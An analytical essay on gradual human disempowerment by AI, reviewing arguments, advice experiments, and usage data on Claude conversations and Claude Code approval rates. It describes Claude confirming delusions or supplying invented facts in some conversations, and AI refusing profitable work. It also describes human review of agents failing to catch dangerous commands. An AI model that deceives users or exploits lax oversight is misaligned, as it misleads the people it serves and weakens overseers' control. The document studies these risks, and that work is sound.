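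The aristocrats seem to me-too weak a precedent for catastrophe, since most of them lost their dominance without losing their homes.

They are better evidence for relative disempowerment, in which owners stay comfortable but no longer make the decisions. Ownership also protects only owners, and most people live on wages. Someone without shares would depend on redistribution by a government that no longer needed their work.

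Those people would still have votes, but Duvenaud expects elections to decide less and less. Candidates would promise to keep humans in charge and protect jobs, then find in office that they had no workable way to slow automation. He also expects politicians to depend on AI advice until they mostly just repeat it, which might well serve voters better at first.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why people without jobs would lose power when they would have more time for politics than ever, and AI to help them organise. Duvenaud answered that governments would restrict them for exactly that reason. A state can tolerate road blockades when most people have to be at work, but perhaps not when 30% or 40% of the population is free to join in every day.

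This answer changes the argument, because a government that bans protest when protest has become too effective is using force against people who still have influence. That is a seizure of power, even if the motive came from slow economic change. The purely gradual version works only if citizens lose their influence before they use it, and Duvenaud gives less reason to expect that.

### Advice from an honest AI

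Another objection is that an AI that really served its users would warn them, if they asked where things were heading, that people were losing control. They could then ask it what to do. Duvenaud himself calls such advice the biggest reason for hope. One participant in the LessWrong discussion doubts that gradual disempowerment is plausible if developers can make each AI system follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost.

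He gives two reasons why it may not be enough. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as he thinks happened before the First World War. Governments and companies may also refuse to let the public have AI that is wholly on the public's side. A government is unlikely to permit an AI that is extremely good at organising protests against it, so it might keep the fully obedient version for itself and give everyone else a restricted one.

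The hospital example shows how much the coordination problem depends on the number of parties who must agree. If each of the twenty hospitals had an honest AI adviser, and every adviser reported that the shared service was closing wards the region needed, the advisers could also draft an agreement to leave together. The twenty chief executives could sign it within a month. Such an agreement would be much harder to reach among eight billion people, or even two hundred governments.

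AI might eventually make large agreements easier too. Wiblin suggests that rival countries could jointly design a system that each could inspect and trust to enforce a deal. Duvenaud accepts that the ability to coordinate will grow, but worries that people's influence will shrink meanwhile, leaving them little say in such agreements by the time they become possible.

A different reply is that people's wishes can conflict. Somebody may want a secure future and also want not to think about politics this evening. An assistant that respects the second wish every evening has followed instructions, even if its user ends up with no influence. Another LessWrong participant calls this the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI that only satisfies people's preferences cannot supply wisdom they lack. An AI that insisted on warning its user would be steering them, which raises the question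 of who is in control.

Even so, humans could keep some control over the future without everyone acting on good advice. One commenter thinks that if only one person in a hundred did, human control might shrink a hundredfold, but only once, and then hold steady. That would still be a huge loss, though not a total one.

An AI might also refuse to carry out plans that would disempower people. But a supplier whose system refused profitable work would probably lose customers to one whose system accepted it, unless a law bound both. Refusal therefore helps most where there are few suppliers or where all of them must follow the same rule.

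### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the view of AI behind most of these arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's effects will arrive over decades, because organisations have to redesign their work before a new technology changes much, and hospitals and other safety-critical institutions have good reasons to be slow. They expect people to spend a growing part of their jobs directing and supervising AI. On this view people remain needed, so claim 3 would not apply.

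Duvenaud does not expect such supervision to last. He predicts that politicians will promise human oversight but that the rules will be ineffective. Wiblin adds that once AI does office work at great speed, a human in the process would slow it down and introduce errors. Both assume far more capable AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do, which explains much of the disagreement.

But supervision can become a formality without any dramatic advance, as it has by year six, when the duty manager approves nearly everything the service recommends.

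Slow adoption does give institutions time to notice problems, rewrite contracts and keep some staff in practice. That is a strong reason to doubt that control over the whole economy will be lost within a decade or two. It is a weaker objection to the claim about joined-up data, because railways and payment networks created lock-in at the pace of normal technology. The twenty hospitals could therefore be locked in even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI.

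### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about technological change. In both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse, nobody organises, and society slides towards disaster almost without opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but on his reading only in passing, and they assume that AI-assisted security forces would contain it.

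He lists several processes that could slow or redirect the slide. Workers who feel threatened may organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters did when they went on strike in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. People also tend to push back when they feel they are losing a freedom, which psychologists call reactance. Countries also differ enough that a single worldwide path seems unlikely. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese state controls both companies and public debate more tightly.

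Jedlička then proposes the idea of a "social singularity", an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect very powerful AI. Fear of the technology could lead to laws, strikes or unrest that alter its development before it arrives. A prediction of disempowerment could therefore help to prevent it.

This is a serious gap in the argument, but it is easier to show that people will resist than that they will win. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, that unrest which a government suppresses can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that a gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before anything interrupted it. His historical cases illustrate possible turning points, but he does not count how often resistance to a technology succeeded, which one would need to know to judge how much resistance lowers the risk.

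If Kulveit and colleagues' second claim is right, past success may be a poor guide. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed scripts, but a strike by people whose work nobody needs costs the employer nothing. Resistance would then have its best chance early, while institutions still depend on the people resisting, and those people can act in time only if they notice what is happening. In the hospital example, a protest by duty managers would probably succeed in year two, but by year ten the region might barely notice it.

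A country that kept people in important roles could serve as a refuge and an example if it did not fall behind economically or militarily. Duvenaud expects that it would fall behind, and suspects that only strong global coordination could make a good outcome stable. He finds that prospect frightening too, because a mistake in designing a global authority could become permanent.

### Permanent or merely long

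The boldest of the six claims is that the loss could be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki would call it permanent only if people lost their practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, along with every realistic way of regaining that ability. They allow that elections and boards might still hold formal authority but be unable to change anything.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another LessWrong discussion, a commenter calls gradual disempowerment a real problem but "not really an existential threat by itself", and says the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger hold a similar view. The 80,000 Hours profile describes the likelihood of the various scenarios as very uncertain. It also lists the objection that a future under benevolent AI might be good even if people had given up control. Duvenaud would prefer that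 people keep control and choose such a future themselves if they want it.

He estimates a 70% to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. This is a personal judgement about all the ways AI could go wrong, and is not derived from a model or data set.

Follow-up work in 2026 has made parts of the mechanism more specific. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, describes a chain in which people's inefficiency leads institutions to delegate more to AI, people's abilities then decline, and resistance eventually becomes impossible. Kulveit and colleagues described people losing bargaining power as they became less needed. Sahoo adds a loss of skill, which would also make people less able to take over again. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's AI, suggests a link from individuals to the economy, in which teams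 of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output no longer reflected human values.

Measurement has made less progress. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that defines it clearly, and that people may not notice the decline until they have ceded authority. Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include distinguishing helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence, and finding the thresholds beyond which influence is hard to recover. Without those thresholds, nobody can say whether a loss is permanent or has just lasted a long time. The twenty hospitals might go ten years without real say over their wards, then regain it in one afternoon if a new health minister cancelled the contract and paid to reopen the telephone desks.

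## Experiments on how far people follow a capable adviser

Most experiments on advice test the third step of the claim, in which an adviser that people need comes to decide for them. A few measure lost skill, which belongs to the second step. People are reluctant to give up formal authority, the right to decide, even when keeping it costs them money. But they often adopt an adviser's answer with little checking, and so give up real authority more readily.

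### Keeping the right to decide

In *The Lure of Authority* (2012), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game. Across all versions, 504 people took part, mostly students in Zurich. In each round, a principal and an agent saw 36 cards, one face up and 35 face down. The face-up card gave each of them 10 points. Among the face-down cards, the principal's favourite gave her 40 points, the agent's favourite gave the agent 40, and the rest gave nothing. Each player chose how much to spend on searching, which set their chance of learning where every card lay. The agent then recommended a card and the principal picked one, unless she had given the agent the right to pick before the search began.

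In two versions, the agent's favourite card also paid the principal 35 points, so under the model she should always have handed over the right to decide. Principals did so in only 35.5% of rounds in one version and 42.7% in the other. Those who handed it over earned 30% more than those who kept it in the first version, and 45% more in the second.

Inexperience explains only part of this. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for handing over, principals still did so only 56.5% of the time in the second half. They had not misjudged the agents either. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they expected the agents to search, and calculated that handing over would have paid in 68% of the cases where principals kept the right in the first version, and in 92% in the second. Principals seem to have disliked being overruled. After handing over the right, those who found their own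 favourite card and then saw the agent pick a different one were less likely to hand over again than those who had found nothing, although the agent's card paid both groups the same.

This is good evidence that people do not easily hand over formal authority. But the claim about joined-up data doesn't require them to, because the role in the hospitals' contract is still to "advise" in year six. The results for principals who kept the right to decide are more relevant. They picked their own favourite every time when they knew where the cards lay, but followed the agent's recommendation in 94.1% of cases when they did not. The right to decide therefore made little difference when they had no information of their own.

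Principals in the game searched harder than the model predicts, which left the agents with less real authority. A duty manager who enjoys being in charge might likewise check more than the effort seems to justify.

Other experiments confirm that people value control for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) reports that people delegate too little, whether they stand to gain or lose. *Control premium*, an entry in an online guide to behavioural economics, describes a 2014 experiment in which people bet either on themselves or on someone else to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their own beliefs about who would get it right, they should have bet on themselves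 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

### When the delegate is an AI

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) offered people the chance to delegate hiring and forecasting decisions, separately to an AI and to a human. Participants were more willing to delegate to the AI, but they used both too little, even after learning that the delegates performed better than they did. Their reluctance therefore seems to come mostly from a wish to decide for themselves rather than from distrust of machines.

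The same preference for AI appears in moral decisions. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) offered participants a choice between two real donations, one paying for a mosquito net for one child and the other for vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant. The two studies had 5,639 participants in total. In the first, which mainly involved students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In the second, which used representative samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the human.

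Delegation to the AI also rose when the decision was harder or had real consequences. It rose from 25.9% when the choice was hypothetical to 29.7% when the money would really go to charity, while delegation to a human fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. People who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its moral ability slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 on a five-point scale, against 2.63). Hüholt and Szech suggest that these participants were persuading themselves of something convenient.

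A hospital board that has to choose which ward to close is in a comparable position, and might welcome a recommendation it can cite as a reason for its choice. Still, about seven in ten participants decided for themselves even in the condition that most favoured the AI. Each participant also made only one decision, on a subject they had no professional knowledge of.

### One adviser for competing sellers

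A coordinating system advises several parties at once, but most experiments don't test this. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*. They put 300 people into pairs of competing sellers and offered two thirds of them the same pricing software. In each round, 60 simulated customers bought from whichever seller was cheaper, at any price up to 4. If both sellers charged 4, each earned 120 that round. If one charged 3 instead, that seller took every customer and earned 180.

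The software learned its strategy in simulations by playing against other algorithms. It charges 4 as long as the other seller does. If the other seller undercuts it, the software drops its price to 1 and returns to 4 once both sellers have charged 1. Two copies playing each other stay at 4 indefinitely, so a simulation without people would suggest that a shared adviser can coordinate a market completely.

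Sellers in one group could either hand over all pricing to software for a whole game or do without it, and on average 53% handed over pricing. Sellers in another group could choose to receive the software's price recommendations, which they were free to change, and 82% did. Both rates fell as people gained experience. In the last of five games, the average market price was 3.1 among sellers with no software, about 2.7 where sellers could hand over pricing, and about 2.2 where they could receive recommendations.

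In at least 62% of the markets in the recommendation group, both sellers had chosen to use the software. If they had all followed its recommendations, those markets alone would have raised the average above 2.4. Instead, sellers tended to follow the recommended price cuts but not the recommendation to raise prices again. This is the strongest laboratory evidence against the third step, because the shared adviser did not control the price even though most people used it.

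The sellers had an obvious reason to disobey, since each could take the other's customers. A duty manager is in much the same position when the service asks her to accept a difficult patient so that a neighbouring hospital can keep a bed free. The experiment is less informative about the many nights when she has nothing to gain by refusing and wants to know where a bed is.

### Following wrong advice

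People defer much more readily when they only want the right answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing over a limited task, such as arithmetic to a calculator. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions for which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others.

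In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who opened the chat followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* reports that across all three experiments, people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

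These rates exaggerate how much the advice changed. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people got about 46% of answers right without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong, so some of the people who followed bad advice would have made a mistake without it. The drop from 46% to 31% is a better measure. By that measure, wrong advice made people miss about a third of the answers they would otherwise have got right. That average includes answers given without opening the chat, so the effect on people who did open it was probably larger.

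Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. The pattern remained when Shaw and Nave put people under time pressure, and when they paid for each right answer and told people at once whether they had been right. A duty manager gets much weaker feedback, because she rarely learns how a patient would have fared at the hospital she did not choose.

Expertise reduces people's tendency to follow wrong advice but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when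 it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

These gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they don't measure how far the readers fell below their unaided performance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a more direct comparison. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy below their unaided level. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

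In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that participants deferred less often and that the way the AI presented its answer had a large effect. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats.

| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's first answer correct | Radiologists gave the same wrong answer | Accuracy compared with no AI |
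|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw a list of alternative diagnoses repeated the AI's mistakes most often, even though such a list might be expected to encourage independent thought. But there were only 20 cases, so each rate is based on between four and seven wrong diagnoses, and a radiologist who gave the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it independently.

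Advice can also make people less willing to admit that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people earn money for accuracy. This may matter more to a hospital than any single error, because a duty manager who thinks "I don't know" telephones someone to find out, and those calls keep her alternative to the service working.

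### Ignoring good advice

Professionals in other studies made too little use of good advice. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it. This difference could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors who copied its answers would have done much better.

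Earlier work had similar results. In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and that the predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses. Also in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands on advice in public-sector decisions, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert when other evidence contradicted the advice. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used to police childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary.

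Doctors may neglect good advice less as they learn to use the tools. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance. It also describes other work suggesting larger gains where doctors had training in AI or the model was part of a shared workflow. Such training makes the advice more useful, but it could also make people more dependent on it.

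*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign of deference to a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers did hardly better than chance at telling from the doctors' notes which patients had used it, and they found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The trial is useful evidence because nobody had planted errors and the doctors were doing their normal work. But comparing notes could miss a few serious mistakes, and each specialist went on to examine the patient in person.

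A duty manager can't do that because she never sees the beds at the other nineteen hospitals, so she has less information of her own to weigh against the recommendation. This difference explains some of the conflicting results, including the contrast in Fehr and colleagues' game between principals who knew the cards and those who did not. It doesn't explain why Dratsch's radiologists still deferred to the advice when they had the mammogram in front of them.

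### Skill after the adviser has gone

The mathematical models of reliance assume that people lose skill when they delegate. Two studies from 2025 measured what happened when people had to work without AI after having access to it.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and others with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, the pupils who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only books and notes. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later drop in exam scores.

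Random assignment makes this good evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. It is weaker evidence that people lose a skill they already have, because the pupils were still learning the material. In the hospitals, it applies most directly to newly hired managers who have never placed a patient by telephone.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced specialists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after. Shaw and Nave cite this study as evidence that repeated deference can erode expertise.

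That reading may be right, but the study was observational. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, and doctors may have had more work or less time. A drop within three months could also reflect less careful looking rather than lost ability, in which case it might disappear soon after doctors stopped using AI. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow the same doctors through several months without AI.

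Together, these studies make the loss of skill in the second step plausible. Neither shows that the loss keeps growing for years, or that an organisation could not restore the skill with training.

### Whether human review restores judgement

Many rules try to keep people in charge by requiring a human to approve what an algorithm recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect. The requirement then makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and moves the blame from the agency that chose it to the clerk who approved its output. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* similarly warns that a checkpoint can become a formality and leave the reviewer responsible for outcomes she could not control. *The social consequences of AI delegation*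 (2026) describes the typical failure as people quickly endorsing an option the machine generated.

The experiments on wrong advice largely support Green, because nearly all the participants were free to reject the advice, and that freedom is all that a bare requirement for approval provides. The useful question is whether better forms of review exist.

Explanations are the most popular remedy for over-reliance, but the evidence for them is mixed. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, step-by-step reasoning was associated with the best results, but some of that gain may have come from the AI being right more often in that format. When they looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the benefit was no longer significant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and occasionally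 make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

Making people think first seems more promising. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that held back the AI's advice. One design asked for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, another made people wait, and a third showed the advice only on request. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. However, people liked them less, and the designs most helped people who already enjoyed effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with little taste for such thinking were the most likely to surrender, so these designs may be least effective for them.

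A manager might instead check only the doubtful recommendations, if she can tell which they are. The University of Cologne's *Collaboration and delegation between humans and artificial intelligence* describes experiments on sorting images in which people could have outperformed every other arrangement, including the AI alone, by passing the right images to the AI. They failed because they misjudged which images were hard for them, even when they tried to delegate well. Checking a random sample of cases would be safer than having the manager choose them herself.

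For the hospitals, that might mean hiding the recommendation for one transfer in twenty until the manager has named her own choice, which would also give her some practice. But if she then has to justify every disagreement in writing and can accept the recommendation with one click, she may soon learn to guess what the service will recommend.

### From ten rounds to six years

Trends within a short experiment are a poor guide to what happens over years, such as by year six of a contract. In the long version of Fehr and colleagues' experiment, delegation rose during the first 25 rounds and then levelled off. In the pricing experiment, use of the software fell from game to game. The radiologists in Dratsch's study deferred after only ten correct suggestions.

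Conditions in the laboratory also stay fixed. The cards pay the same however often the agent has chosen, and nobody removes a card because people have stopped picking it. Hospitals, by contrast, close wards, retire the staff who remember the old arrangement, and hire people who have known only the new one. They can also audit the operator or rewrite the contract, which no participant in these experiments could do. The experiments therefore barely test the fourth step. They may understate how far authority moves, but they may equally understate an organisation's ability to take it back.

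In a longer trial, a health ministry could introduce the service in some places before others, in random order, and each year compare the placements managers make without its help. To test for authority, the operator could vary which of two equally suitable hospitals the service recommended and count how often patients went to the recommended one.

Randomising individual hospitals would not work well, because the service also affects neighbouring hospitals. The ministry would have to randomise whole regions, so all twenty hospitals would count as a single case. A convincing trial would need dozens of such regions and most of a decade.

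## Usage records of what people hand over to deployed AI

Most experiments on advice last an hour or two, and the people in them have little at stake. Companies that run AI services have records of millions of people using AI for their own purposes, some over hundreds of sessions. These records show what people ask for and approve, but seldom what they would have done without the AI. Someone who consults an assistant forty times a day may still make every decision herself, so heavy use doesn't show that the assistant has any authority.

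The largest published studies cover cases where one person works with one assistant, so they are more useful for understanding the duty manager than for understanding the twenty hospitals.

### Conversations that could lead people astray

*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, during one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, but this study looks for a smaller kind of disempowerment. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

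This definition leaves out many transfers of real authority. Under it, deferring to somebody is not disempowering in itself, and neither is losing a skill that no longer matters, such as navigating by the stars once one has GPS. A duty manager who followed the service every night and shared its priorities would have handed over real authority without being disempowered in this sense.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment, which a language model rated as none, mild, moderate or severe. For a person's actions, the rating is mild if she asks something like "should I send this now?" but makes the decision herself, moderate if she regularly asks what to do about significant matters, and severe if she hands over many decisions in different parts of her life.

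Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented facts, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those on health and less than 1% of those on software development.

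The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretting something they had done on Claude's advice in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then said things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret a message have no particular reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

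Ordinary delegation is far more common. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026), three outside research groups, including teams from Stanford and Oxford, examined about 250,000 conversations and found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. The sample included programming sessions, where people routinely hand over whole tasks. The two results are compatible because a person can delegate an important task and get exactly what she wanted.

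### Approval and the trend over time

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The pattern reversed when they later regretted what they had done, but not when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

These ratings are consistent with the incentive to cultivate reliance in Oberman's model, but they do not test it, because they compare different conversations rather than the same answer given to different people. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, which developers use during training to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. So the incentive was weaker than users' raw ratings would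 suggest, but the preference model also did little to discourage such answers.

Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase.

The researchers do not claim to know the cause. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued for months instead of jumping at the release. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also produce the trend by themselves, because if users have fewer plain failures to complain about, troubling conversations will make up a larger share of the ones they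 rate.

Another problem with using this trend as evidence for the fourth step of the claim, the growth of authority, is that the study treats each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether anyone relied on Claude more in December than in January. Within single conversations, people who handed over decisions mostly kept doing so at a steady level.

### Programmers who stop approving each step

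Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring this because it compares users by experience. It covers Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers that can edit files and run commands. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

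Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops.) This makes it harder to read the previous result as reliance growing with use. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

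A rough calculation suggests that this is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve each action and at another when they don't, and only the share of turns without approvals changes, from 20% to 40%. For the average to rise from 5% to 9%, they would have to interrupt 1% of turns with approvals and 21% of turns without. Such a large gap is possible, but more likely some of the rise has another cause. Anthropic suggests that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

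Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

### Lost control or better supervision

Whether these programmers lost control depends partly on how much they had when they approved every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests they had little. Users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.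 An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Together, the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is much better evidence of authority than an approval rate, because hardly any programmer would have chosen those commands herself. The testers could refuse, but in most cases the agent's proposal would have gone ahead. But they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and might have read more carefully at work. Anthropic also sells the product, and reports that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more batches of code changes.

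People pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Anthropic describes overall strategy as the level where users most want to exercise judgement. Another Anthropic analysis, of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, similarly found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans.

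For programmers, the change looks more like better supervision than lost control, because they gave up a check that mostly wasn't working and kept the one they use. Software also makes this kind of supervision unusually easy, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works and can usually undo a mistake. Anthropic accepts that the shift may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. A duty manager who stopped approving transfers and only watched for trouble would often notice a problem after the ambulance had left.

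*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes three practices that people tend to lump together as "oversight": auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering it. Programmers who interrupt more are monitoring and steering, but the usage figures do not show whether they interrupt in time or how often they miss something a good audit would find.

### Who changes the setting

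A programmer who turns off approvals has expressly given the agent more authority, so most of the rise from 20% to 40% does not show agents gaining authority they were not given. A programmer who clicks "approve" fifty times without reading is a better example, because her settings still require her to decide each step.

In August 2026, Anthropic began using auto mode by default in new sessions for individual and team customers who had not chosen another setting. In this mode, an automated check blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own systems, and allows the rest. Users can switch back with a keyboard shortcut, but for those who keep the default, Anthropic decides how much the agent may do without asking, and Anthropic's software checks the agent's actions.

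Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision by its developer, separate from how capable the agent is. The new default is a clear example, and it may well be safer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the users or their work. The equivalent in the hospital example would be the operator finding that managers missed most bad placements and replacing their approval with a second program of its own. Patients might be better off, but the hospitals would have lost their only independent check.

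### AI developers as early heavy users

AI companies hand over more of their own work to AI than almost anyone else, so they may show where other organisations are heading. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) adds that Claude contributed to more than 90% of the research work but was not fully autonomous in any part of it.

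Google DeepMind's account a month later sounds more cautious. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is not entirely consistent with an interview published on 29 November, in which Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

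Outside these two companies, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Sonar of 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. The figures measure quite different things:

| Who and when | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Research and development work that Claude led | 26% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Research work to which Claude contributed | Over 90% |
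| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Code changes that needed a human to steer or contribute | About 88% |
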